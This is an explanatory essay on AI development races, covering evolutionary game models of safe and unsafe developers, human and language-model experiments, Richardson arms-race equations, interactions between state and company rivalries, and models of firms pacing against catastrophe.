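AI still contributes mainly as an assistant. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successor. In an earlier METR test, reported by The Decoder, six models made only small contributions to speeding up the training of a small language model that people had already heavily optimised.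 Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that picks the apples within easy reach. It saves people work at first but does not help with the fruit higher up.

METR studied only Anthropic, so its result doesn't show whether the feedback is widening the company's lead. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the acceleration could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, rivals could copy at least part of what is speeding Anthropic up.

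## What happens when players learn instead of calculating?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an evolutionary model of an AI race in which players copy successful strategies instead of calculating their best choice. Researchers have since used versions of this game in experiments with people and with language models.

### Copying with mistakes

The model has a population of 100 players, who race against each other in pairs. Now and then one player, A, compares its average payoff, f_A, with the payoff of another player, B. It adopts B's strategy with probability

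1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The number β measures how much payoffs influence copying. If β is zero, A copies B half the time regardless of payoffs. If β is 0.1 and B earns 10 more than A, A copies B 73 percent of the time. A player can therefore copy a strategy that earns less than its own. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random, so no strategy disappears permanently.

In a large population with two strategies, the strategy that earns more when half the players use each is more likely to take over. Game theorists call it *risk-dominant*.

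### When unsafe play spreads

A safe developer needs W rounds to finish the race. An unsafe developer is v times as fast, so it needs only W/v. In every round, the two developers split a benefit b from their current AI products in proportion to their speeds, and each safe developer pays a cost c. With b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5, one developer's payoffs per round are as follows:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
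|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(v + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | vb/(v + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

The first developer to finish also wins a prize B, which the two share if they tie. A developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, while its rival loses nothing.

Han and colleagues compare strategies by their average payoff per round. When the prize is large and near, B/W is much larger than b, so only the prize matters. In units of B/W, two safe developers get 1/2 each, and a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets v(1 − p) against a safe one and v(1 − p)/2 against another unsafe one. These last two payoffs include v because an unsafe developer collects the prize in fewer rounds.

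The developers as a group do better if all are safe when 1/2 is greater than v(1 − p)/2, which means that

p > 1 − 1/v.

Safe play is more likely to take over if it earns more in an evenly split population. This requires 1/2 to be greater than v(1 − p) + v(1 − p)/2, or

p > 1 − 1/(3v).

When v is 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe play tends to spread even though it leaves the developers worse off.

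| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | More likely to spread | Better for the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Safe | Safe |

At a risk of 50 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67 percent, a developer facing a safe rival earns more by being safe too, so the game becomes a trust game and the outcome depends on how many developers start out safe. At a risk of 70 percent, safe play earns more only when at least 82 percent of the population is already safe, and at 90 percent that threshold falls to 18 percent.

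Han and colleagues conclude that when the risk is below 33 percent, enforcing safety would suppress useful speed. They count only what the developers earn. At a risk of 20 percent, two unsafe developers together earn 1.2 prizes in the time that two safe ones earn one, but they suffer 0.6 setbacks on average. If each setback cost the public more than a third of a prize, the losses would exceed the gain.

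The conclusion also assumes that faster developers can go on to win further prizes. This may be true of a series of narrow AI products, but AGI might be a prize that can be won only once. Two unsafe developers would then earn less than two safe ones at any level of risk, (1 − p)/2 each instead of 1/2, unless getting AGI sooner was valuable in itself. Unsafe play would still tend to spread when the risk was below 67 percent.

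### When the prize is far away

If W is very large, the prize adds almost nothing to each round and developers compete for current sales. Han and colleagues include a simple penalty. In each round, an unsafe developer has a probability q of being found out and losing its sales. If only one developer is found out, its rival gets all of that round's sales.

If q is 60 percent and the other numbers stay the same, two safe developers still earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe ones earn 1.28(1 − p) each, which is more when p is below 22 percent. But in a mixed pair, the safe developer now earns about 2 and the unsafe one less than 1, so safe play tends to take over whatever the risk. When p is below 22 percent, the inspections therefore suppress speed that would have benefited the developers.

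Han and colleagues find a similar problem even without inspections, because some players are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their rival's last move. These players make safe play more likely to spread than unsafe play once p exceeds 25 percent, even though the developers would earn more from unsafe play until p reaches 50 percent. But the model leaves out the risk that a conditionally safe player takes while copying an unsafe rival. If that player faced the same risk as its rival, both thresholds would be 50 percent and the problem would disappear.

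### Penalties, rewards and extra rivals

When the prize is near, inspections have almost no effect, because an unsafe developer risks only one round's sales. The effect is still tiny if the developer also loses its sales in later rounds, so a penalty has to put the prize at risk to deter it.

The payoffs above show how large such a penalty would need to be. Suppose p is 50 percent and a regulator also denies an unsafe winner the prize with probability f, in which case nobody receives it. Safe play becomes more likely to spread when (1 − p)(1 − f) is below 1/(3v), which requires f to be at least 56 percent. A reward could achieve the same result, but each safe developer would have to receive about 31 percent of the prize over the course of the race, whether it won or lost.

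Extra rivals make unsafe play harder to stop. With N developers, the threshold for safe play to spread becomes

1 − 1/[vN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)],

which rises from 78 percent for two developers to 94 percent for five. One unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. The level of risk at which the developers would be better off if all were safe stays at 33 percent.

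### Networks with a few large players

In the basic model, any player can meet and copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places players on networks where they can race against and copy only their neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results barely changed. On *scale-free* networks, where most players have a few links and a few hubs have many, unsafe play became much rarer when the prize was near.

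Hubs have so much influence because players add up their earnings from every race. A safe hub whose neighbours have copied it earns more than an unsafe hub in the same position if p is above 33 percent. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of links, the results largely returned to those for equal players.

When the prize was near, making the best-connected players permanently safe sharply reduced unsafe play in the rest of the population. Giving permanently safe players extra money or speed did not make up for having too few of them. When the prize was far away, one permanently safe player among 1,000, placed in the best-connected position, was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even when the risk was low and unsafe play would have earned more.

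Supervising only the most influential developers may not be enough. If a handful of leading AI labs all compete with one another, they resemble the basic model more than a network of hubs. A real lab can also see that a hub is rich because it competes in many markets, so it need not assume that copying the hub's safety policy would bring the same income.

### What people did

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the game on people and reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

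Each person played a company and chose "SAFE" or "UNSAFE" in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. The first table above gives the round payoffs. The race ended at random after five or more rounds. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen "UNSAFE", multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

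For a race of average length, nine rounds, the expected earnings of players who never change their choice are as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, a player who expects the other to be safe throughout does better by being safe throughout than by being unsafe throughout. But a single unsafe move is enough to win by half a step, and over nine rounds it carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who makes one unsafe move earns about 103 units at the 60 percent level and 99 at the 90 percent level. Raising the maximum risk therefore does little to discourage that move.

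Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions: that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk, measured by which of six gambles they chose, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time at both levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

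The researchers added the 10 percent level after seeing the first results. Unsafe play rose to 64 percent at that level, an increase that is only just statistically significant. However, they ran the three levels at different times, and the participants differed. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players at the 10 percent level and 23 percent at the 60 percent level. In regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, unsafe play does not differ significantly between risk levels.

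An exploratory analysis, not planned in advance, found a clearer pattern, in which people were more likely to be unsafe after their rival had been. When the race was roughly level and a player had just been safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This is significant in a model that includes the player's first choice (p = 0.048), but not in one without it (p = 0.113). When a player had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice fell the further behind the player was. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so a player's position partly reflects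 its past choices.

When another analysis allowed for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play than others, the estimated influence of the rival's last move fell by roughly half, and neither that influence nor the effect of position was quite statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the patterns as associations and do not claim that one round's choice caused the next. The results are consistent with the theory that players who are behind gamble, but they are not a strong test of it.

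### Does the evolutionary model explain the results?

Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. They chose these strategies after seeing how people played, so the model can show that copying and imitation could produce the observed pattern, but the same data cannot confirm the model.

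The fit depends heavily on random behaviour. With β at 2, so that payoffs strongly guide copying, the model predicts that unsafe play falls from 98 to 2 percent as the risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, but people's unsafe play stayed at 56 percent. At the lowest risk level, the model predicts 99 percent unsafe play, and the observed figure was 64 percent.

The best fit sets β at 0.01 and has players try a random strategy 5 percent of the time. With this β, a strategy that earns 50 units more than a player's current one has only a 62 percent chance of being copied. If all four strategies were equally common, players would act unsafely about half the time, so a model with this much noise will come fairly close to the human figures whatever the payoffs are.

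The researchers added the 10 percent risk level to check the revised model's prediction of clearer differences at low risk, and the result was in the predicted direction. This was a partial test, and a stronger one would fix the strategies and the value of β in advance, then predict how a new group of people would play under different payoffs.

### What language models did

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported results from the same game, played by seven AI language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were unsafe 22 and 33 percent of the time, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was closest to the human average of 56 percent.

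The next table shows how unsafe play varied with the maximum risk for five of the models. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

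The Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, as the researchers had expected people to do. Claude Opus 5 changed its play the most, going from almost entirely unsafe at 10 percent risk to almost entirely safe at 90 percent.

People differed from one another much more than copies of most of the models did. A computer program sorted the players' first five rounds into 11 common patterns, and people appeared in all of them. Every Claude Opus 5 game fitted one of two patterns, both of which began with two safe moves. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but it played differently, and more than half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

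Telling a model to act as a highly risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A lab or user that deploys such a model as an agent could change its behaviour with one sentence in its instructions, so the averages do not show a fixed attitude to safety.

The researchers tested larger groups only with the two small OpenAI models. In groups of three, four and five, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither became steadily less safe as the groups grew. Each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, and the payoffs changed with group size, so the results do not isolate the effect of competition.

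It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Its choices also changed with the story used to present the game, even when the rules were identical. It never made unsafe choices when the story was about technology, but made them up to about a third of the time in other stories.

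Because each model played only against itself, the study cannot show how a cautious model would respond to a reckless one. Two copies of a cautious model may stay safe only because neither makes the first unsafe move.

### What role-play can add

Both experiments gave players only two choices. In a role-playing exercise, participants can also negotiate, keep secrets or break an agreement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2025) used such exercises to study AI races in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. Role-play can reveal moves that a modeller has left out and show how an agreement that looks stable in theory might fail. It is much less useful for estimating how often something would happen, because the organisers choose the scenario and the players do not face the real consequences.

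### A private setback instead of a shared disaster

In the two experiments, only a winner could suffer a setback, so falling behind protected a player, unlike in models with a shared disaster. At the 90 percent level, the only stable strategy of the four in the fitted model is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, a player who does this stays half a step behind and earns the higher payoffs from unsafe play without risking a setback.

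Han and colleagues tested a version of their model in which a setback also destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. When the prize is near, the thresholds stay the same, because a developer that has lost the race has almost no earnings left to lose. When the prize is far away, unsafe play spreads more easily, because being safe no longer protects a developer from its rival's setback. This suggests that a shared setback would not make players safer, though people might be more careful if they could ruin someone else.

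The experimental game also makes a disaster hardly worse than defeat. A winner who suffers a setback ends the race with nothing, while a safe player who loses to an unsafe one earns about 5 units on average. In models where fear sustains a joint pause, a disaster must be much worse than losing. An experiment could test whether fear has this effect by starting both players with a sum larger than the prize and taking it from both if either suffers a setback.

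## How do races between states and between companies interact?

American AI labs race one another while the United States races China. Most race models describe only one of these contests. Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race equations are a good starting point for connecting the two contests, because they separate how a state responds to a rival from what it would do anyway.

### Richardson's equations

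Let x and y be the armaments of two states, A and B. In Richardson's model they change at the rates

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The *reaction* terms k and l measure how strongly each state responds to the other's stock. The *burden* terms a and b measure how much the cost of a state's own stock holds it back. The constants g and h stand for *grievance*, which makes a state arm even against an unarmed rival. Each state simply reacts, whereas the players in most race models look for a best reply.

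Suppose that B's stock rises by one unit. A arms until its extra burden balances the extra threat, which happens when its own stock has risen by k/a. B responds to each unit of that rise with l/b units of its own. One full round therefore multiplies the original increase by kl/(ab), and the rounds die out only if this is less than 1:

ab > kl.

When the condition holds, setting both rates of change to zero shows where A's stock settles:

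x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl).

If both states have a burden of 1, a reaction of 0.5 and a grievance of 10, each state's stock settles at 15/0.75, or 20. If both reaction terms are 1.2 instead, each round of responses multiplies an increase by 1.44, and the stocks never settle. Starting from zero, each stock passes 300 within ten years.

Grievance affects how high the stocks go, but not whether they settle. In a race with strong reactions, though, goodwill (negative grievance) can make the outcome depend on the starting point. If the reaction terms are 1.2 and each grievance is −10, two states disarm if their combined stocks start below 100 and arm without limit if they start above it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) credits Intriligator and Brito (1984) with reframing arms races in terms of such thresholds, and uses equations of the same family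 to model a contest between attack and defence with AI.

Governments also take time to respond. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag and nonlinear terms for propaganda. In Richardson's original equations, a lag in responding to the rival does not change the stability condition, but it slows a runaway race. When the reaction terms are 1.2, a one-year lag cuts the long-run growth rate from 20 percent a year to about 9 percent.

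### Spirals and deterrence

Two states can have positive reaction terms even if both want only to be safe. State A cannot tell whether state B's new weapons are for defence, so it arms as a precaution. B takes this as a sign of hostility and arms further. International relations scholars call this the *spiral model*. On this model, reassurance is the better policy, since a threatening response would confirm the rival's fears.

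The opposing *deterrence* view holds that the rival wants more than safety, takes advantage of weakness and backs down when it meets strength. The simplest way to model this is to make B's reaction term negative. If that term is −0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, A settles at 12 and B at 4. If A's constant then rises from 10 to 16, A's build-up deters B, whose stock falls to 1.6. With a positive reaction term, B would have armed more.

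Both views appear in debates about AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, follow the spiral model. They argue that adversaries who see American AI as a severe threat may take extreme preventive action, even if AI could never shift the balance of power as much as they fear. The United States could reduce this danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for racing is closer to the deterrence view. He expected a healthy American lead to let Washington negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that China might start a preventive war or refuse to be intimidated.

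The same events can support either the spiral model or deterrence. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes American technology controls and China's response as a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. A supporter of the spiral model would see this as proof that the controls backfired, while a supporter of deterrence could reply that the controls were too weak.

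### What would the stock be for AI?

Applying Richardson's model to AI requires a quantity that can be counted. Computing power is probably the closest match to a stock of weapons, because chips are physical objects that cost money to run and become obsolete. Spending is easier to find in company accounts, but it is a yearly flow, and much of it pays for ordinary commercial services. Capability matters most for power and is the hardest to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong.

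AI capability also spreads in a way that missiles do not. In Gan's two-country model, ideas leak from the leader to the follower, so the follower's stock of capability would rise with the leader's even if the follower felt no threat.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the reaction terms for AI. Both countries are spending more, but they may be responding to the same commercial opportunity rather than to each other. Two states that do not react to each other and each have a constant of 20 would settle at 20 each, as the states in the first example do. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need an event that directly affects only one country, such as a boom in A's market that raises A's constant by 10. If the reaction terms are 0.5, A's stock rises from 20 to about 33 and B's to about 27. If they are zero, A's stock rises to 30 and B's stays at 20.

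The available evidence suggests that China has reacted only weakly to the American pursuit of AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. This evidence comes mostly from public documents, which would not reveal a secret programme. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI.

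### Companies inside competing states

The boom in A's market shows how a race between companies can intensify a race between states. A's labs might be competing only with one another, but B's government sees a rival getting stronger, and B's stock rises by a third.

Competition between states also makes it harder for a government to slow its own companies. Suppose that two governments, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their companies. They divide an advantage worth 100, equally if they make the same choice. If only one restrains its companies, it gets 20 and the other gets 80. A disaster leaves both with nothing, and its probability is 10 percent if both restrain their companies, 50 percent if only one does and 60 percent if neither does. A's expected payoff comes first in each cell.

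| | B restrains its companies | B leaves them free |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains its companies** | 45, 45 | 10, 40 |
| **A leaves them free** | 40, 10 | 20, 20 |

If B does not restrain its companies, restraint by A lowers the risk of disaster from 60 to 50 percent but cuts A's share of the advantage from 50 to 20 percent, so A's expected payoff falls from 20 to 10. If B does restrain its companies, A does better to restrain its own. This is a trust game, and A should choose restraint only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

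A's companies can exploit this. Suppose a rule would reduce their sales, and A's government believes that B is 75 percent likely to restrain its own companies. The government plans to regulate because it expects 36.25 from restraint and 35 from leaving its companies free. If the companies convince it that the probability is only 50 percent, which they can do without denying that AI is dangerous, these figures become 27.5 and 30, and it drops the rule. If B then sees that A's companies are unregulated and responds in kind, their warning comes true, and each government gets 20 instead of the 45 it would get if both restrained their companies.

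A foreign rival also gives the companies themselves less reason to accept a rule. In Gan's model of domestic competition, labs would gain jointly from a speed limit that bound them all. They gain less if a foreign lab outside the limit can win the prize.

Governments can also put pressure on companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes role-playing exercises in which states competed through companies in most games, using funding, contracts and public-private partnerships. In a large minority of games, states competed directly, which often required them to nationalise companies. Races purely between companies arose mainly when states gave the companies broad autonomy and ignored the risks.

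### Few models include both races

In a full model, labs would choose their speed, governments would choose rules for those labs, and each government would respond to the other. Political scientists have long studied *two-level games*, in which a government bargains abroad while answering to interests at home, but AI-specific versions are rare.

Most models of AI regulation leave out competition between states. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023) describes a game between a regulator and AI companies in which one side moves first and the other responds. *Trust AI Regulation* (2024) points out that companies may move abroad to avoid burdensome rules, and calls it essential to model competition between regulatory blocs. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary regulator for competing labs. The paper leaves open what would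 happen if a government pressed or paid a lab to ignore that regulator, or ran its own national programme.

*AI Sovereignty* (2026) includes two rival nations, each of which builds national power through activity at lower levels. The model is qualitative and consists of cause-and-effect diagrams, so it can show that one nation's progress may provoke its rival to obstruct that progress, but not when this would happen.

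Gan's two papers of November 2026 come closest to modelling how the two races interact. They use the same equations for capability and danger, but one solves the race between labs and the other treats each country as a single developer. The second paper shows how far a country can slow its labs without losing its lead. If the labs advance more slowly than the follower does through its own research, the follower overtakes them unless they finish first. A milder slowdown may preserve the lead but shorten the time the follower would later need to catch up.

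Gan also studies a joint pause in which each country monitors the other. The pause can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Even then, it is also an equilibrium for both countries to race. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the more chips it can use and the less time it needs to reach the frontier frozen by the pause.

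In Gan's example, a follower that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would take 12 months to catch the leader. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would take only 5.7 months. The pause can be sustained only while this catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, so it can last about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the pause could not be sustained at all. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up even at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

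The race between companies could weaken an agreement between states even if no one breaks it. Companies that are not allowed to train stronger models may still buy chips to serve customers, and those chips would let anyone who cheats train a banned model faster. A limit on new data centres would slow this buildup, but it would also restrict ordinary business and give companies another reason to oppose the agreement. Gan's numbers depend on assumed national payoffs, and the model treats each country as one developer, so it cannot show how companies would lobby.

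### Can talk of a race start one?

In the example with two governments, companies changed policy by changing what one government expected of the other. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race could itself be dangerous. They considered the risks of both the narrative and an actual race, including neglect of safety and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the narrative had some basis, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

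*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a feedback loop in which governments invest in AI because they fear missing out, the investment encourages talk of a race, and the talk makes everyone more anxious. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

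Richardson's equations show how exaggeration could have this effect. In the stable example, both reaction terms are 0.5 and each state settles at 20. If A believes that B has twice as many weapons as it really has, A behaves as if its reaction term were 1, and A settles at 40 and B at 30. If both states make this mistake, kl equals ab, so the stability condition fails and each stock grows by 10 a year indefinitely.

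Later research has found much more evidence that companies use race rhetoric than that this rhetoric causes racing. The Transformer article draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues. According to the article, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the national AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every proposal. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has found similar arguments in debates over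 competition law, data privacy and industrial policy.

Companies use the rivalry between the United States and China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites it in favour of strict export controls on chips, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, but the US government later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that the United States has not consistently tried to race.

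There is less evidence about the effect on China. The American plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that at a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, just after the plan appeared, a Chinese participant said this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, and it concerns policy debate rather than a change in spending. The evidence is also not fully independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped propose the idea that the narrative could be self-fulfilling, co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article. To show that talk itself causes racing, researchers would need to find that Chinese plans or budgets changed after American statements, and separate the effect of those statements from that of new American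 models and chip controls.

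## What could make rivals hold back?

A company that expects its rival to hold back may do the same, even if nobody can force either of them to. Fudenberg and Koh study this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, using a model in which two firms that care only about profit choose how fast to develop AI. Some proposals would change the payoffs to make restraint more attractive, for instance by sharing the winner's profits or making developers pay for the harm they cause.

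### When pacing pays

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. AI is harmless up to a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. Once the most capable AI is above the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits. A firm paces when it advances along the threshold at speed g and races when it advances at full speed.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Suppose that both firms are exactly at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without risk. If both race, their profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but with a hazard rate λ of losing everything. With a discount rate r, the two choices are worth these multiples of current yearly profit:

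both pace: 1/[r − g(α − β)]

both race: 1/[r + λ − (α − β)].

Pacing is at least as good when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth firms give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, it equals 0.05, so tied firms do better by pacing once racing carries a hazard of 5 percent a year. In the full model, the hazard can rise as AI moves further above the threshold, so λ stands for the *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount.

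### When firms will actually pace

The inequality compares two joint choices, but each firm controls only its own speed.

Pacing is an equilibrium whenever the inequality holds, because each firm sees the other's progress at once. If one firm starts racing, its rival immediately does the same, so the first firm gains no lead and gets only the value of a joint race. When the inequality fails, pacing cannot last, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race by racing.

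Racing can also be an equilibrium. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses α for each unit of progress it gives up, rather than α − β, because its rival's progress still reduces its profit. Slowing down is worthwhile only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α. In the following example, α is 0.3, β is 0.2, g is 0.5 and r is 0.2, so this second limit is 0.15.

| Effective hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium strategies |
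|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.7 | 7.7 | Racing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.10, both firms would prefer to pace, but each may race because it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader at the threshold slows down until the follower catches up. If both firms then pace, they are permanently safe. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and earns 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start.

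Above the second limit, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium, but firms may still race in some situations. Even under the pacing strategy, they keep racing if they are too far past the threshold. At a hazard of 0.10 in the example above, tied firms pause if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If catching up would take longer, the danger and lost growth during the wait outweigh the benefit of pausing. The gap grows as fast during a race as it shrinks during a pause, so two tied firms that have raced for more than about 2.3 years past the threshold will not pause.

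Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two limits from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. But if the hazard rises in proportion to AI's distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms. When the hazard rises this way, more patient firms are also more willing to pace, because the worst dangers of a race come later.

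Firms can also support pacing with a threat to race forever after any breach. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the threat is credible, and it works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. But the arrangement firms prefer may not be the safest. Fudenberg and Koh find cases in which both firms would earn more under an arrangement that includes turns of risky development than they would by pacing.

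### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing becomes harder if each firm can see its rival's AI only after a delay, which hides that a firm has sped up. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is final, a delay instead hides that a firm has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model stays hidden for a period L before its developer deploys it, and that until then it earns nothing and creates no danger.

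A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival can then race too, but because both firms have the same top speed, it never closes the gap. Starting in secret is therefore worth more to a firm than a joint race, so the inequality no longer guarantees that pacing is an equilibrium.

In the example, with a constant hazard above the threshold, pacing remains an equilibrium for delays of up to about eight months if the hazard is 0.06, and up to about four years if it is 0.10. At 0.15 or more, pacing is an equilibrium whatever the delay, but so is a joint race. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting progress before deployment.

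The assumption that hidden AI is harmless may be too optimistic. If a firm's hidden AI could cause a disaster, secret racing would endanger both firms before either could respond. The model also has only two firms. Because the danger depends on the most capable AI, a third firm that raced past them would make their restraint useless.

### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety: they trust one another, they gain a lot if all of them cooperate, they lose a lot if none of them does, a company that cooperates alone loses little, and a company that exploits a cooperative rival gains little.

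The trust game with which the formal models began shows how these conditions work together. Joint restraint was worth 3 to each side, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and holding back alone 0. A developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do so. Any one of these changes lowers that figure to 33 percent:

- joint restraint is worth 4 instead of 3;
- racing alone is worth 1 instead of 2;
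- a joint race is worth 0.5 instead of 1;
- holding back alone is worth 0.5 instead of 0.

In a prisoner's dilemma, trust cannot help until each developer gains more from joint restraint than from racing while the other holds back. Askell and colleagues also warn that very rapid progress would make cooperation harder, because developers would have fewer chances to respond to one another's choices.

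### Sharing the winner's profits

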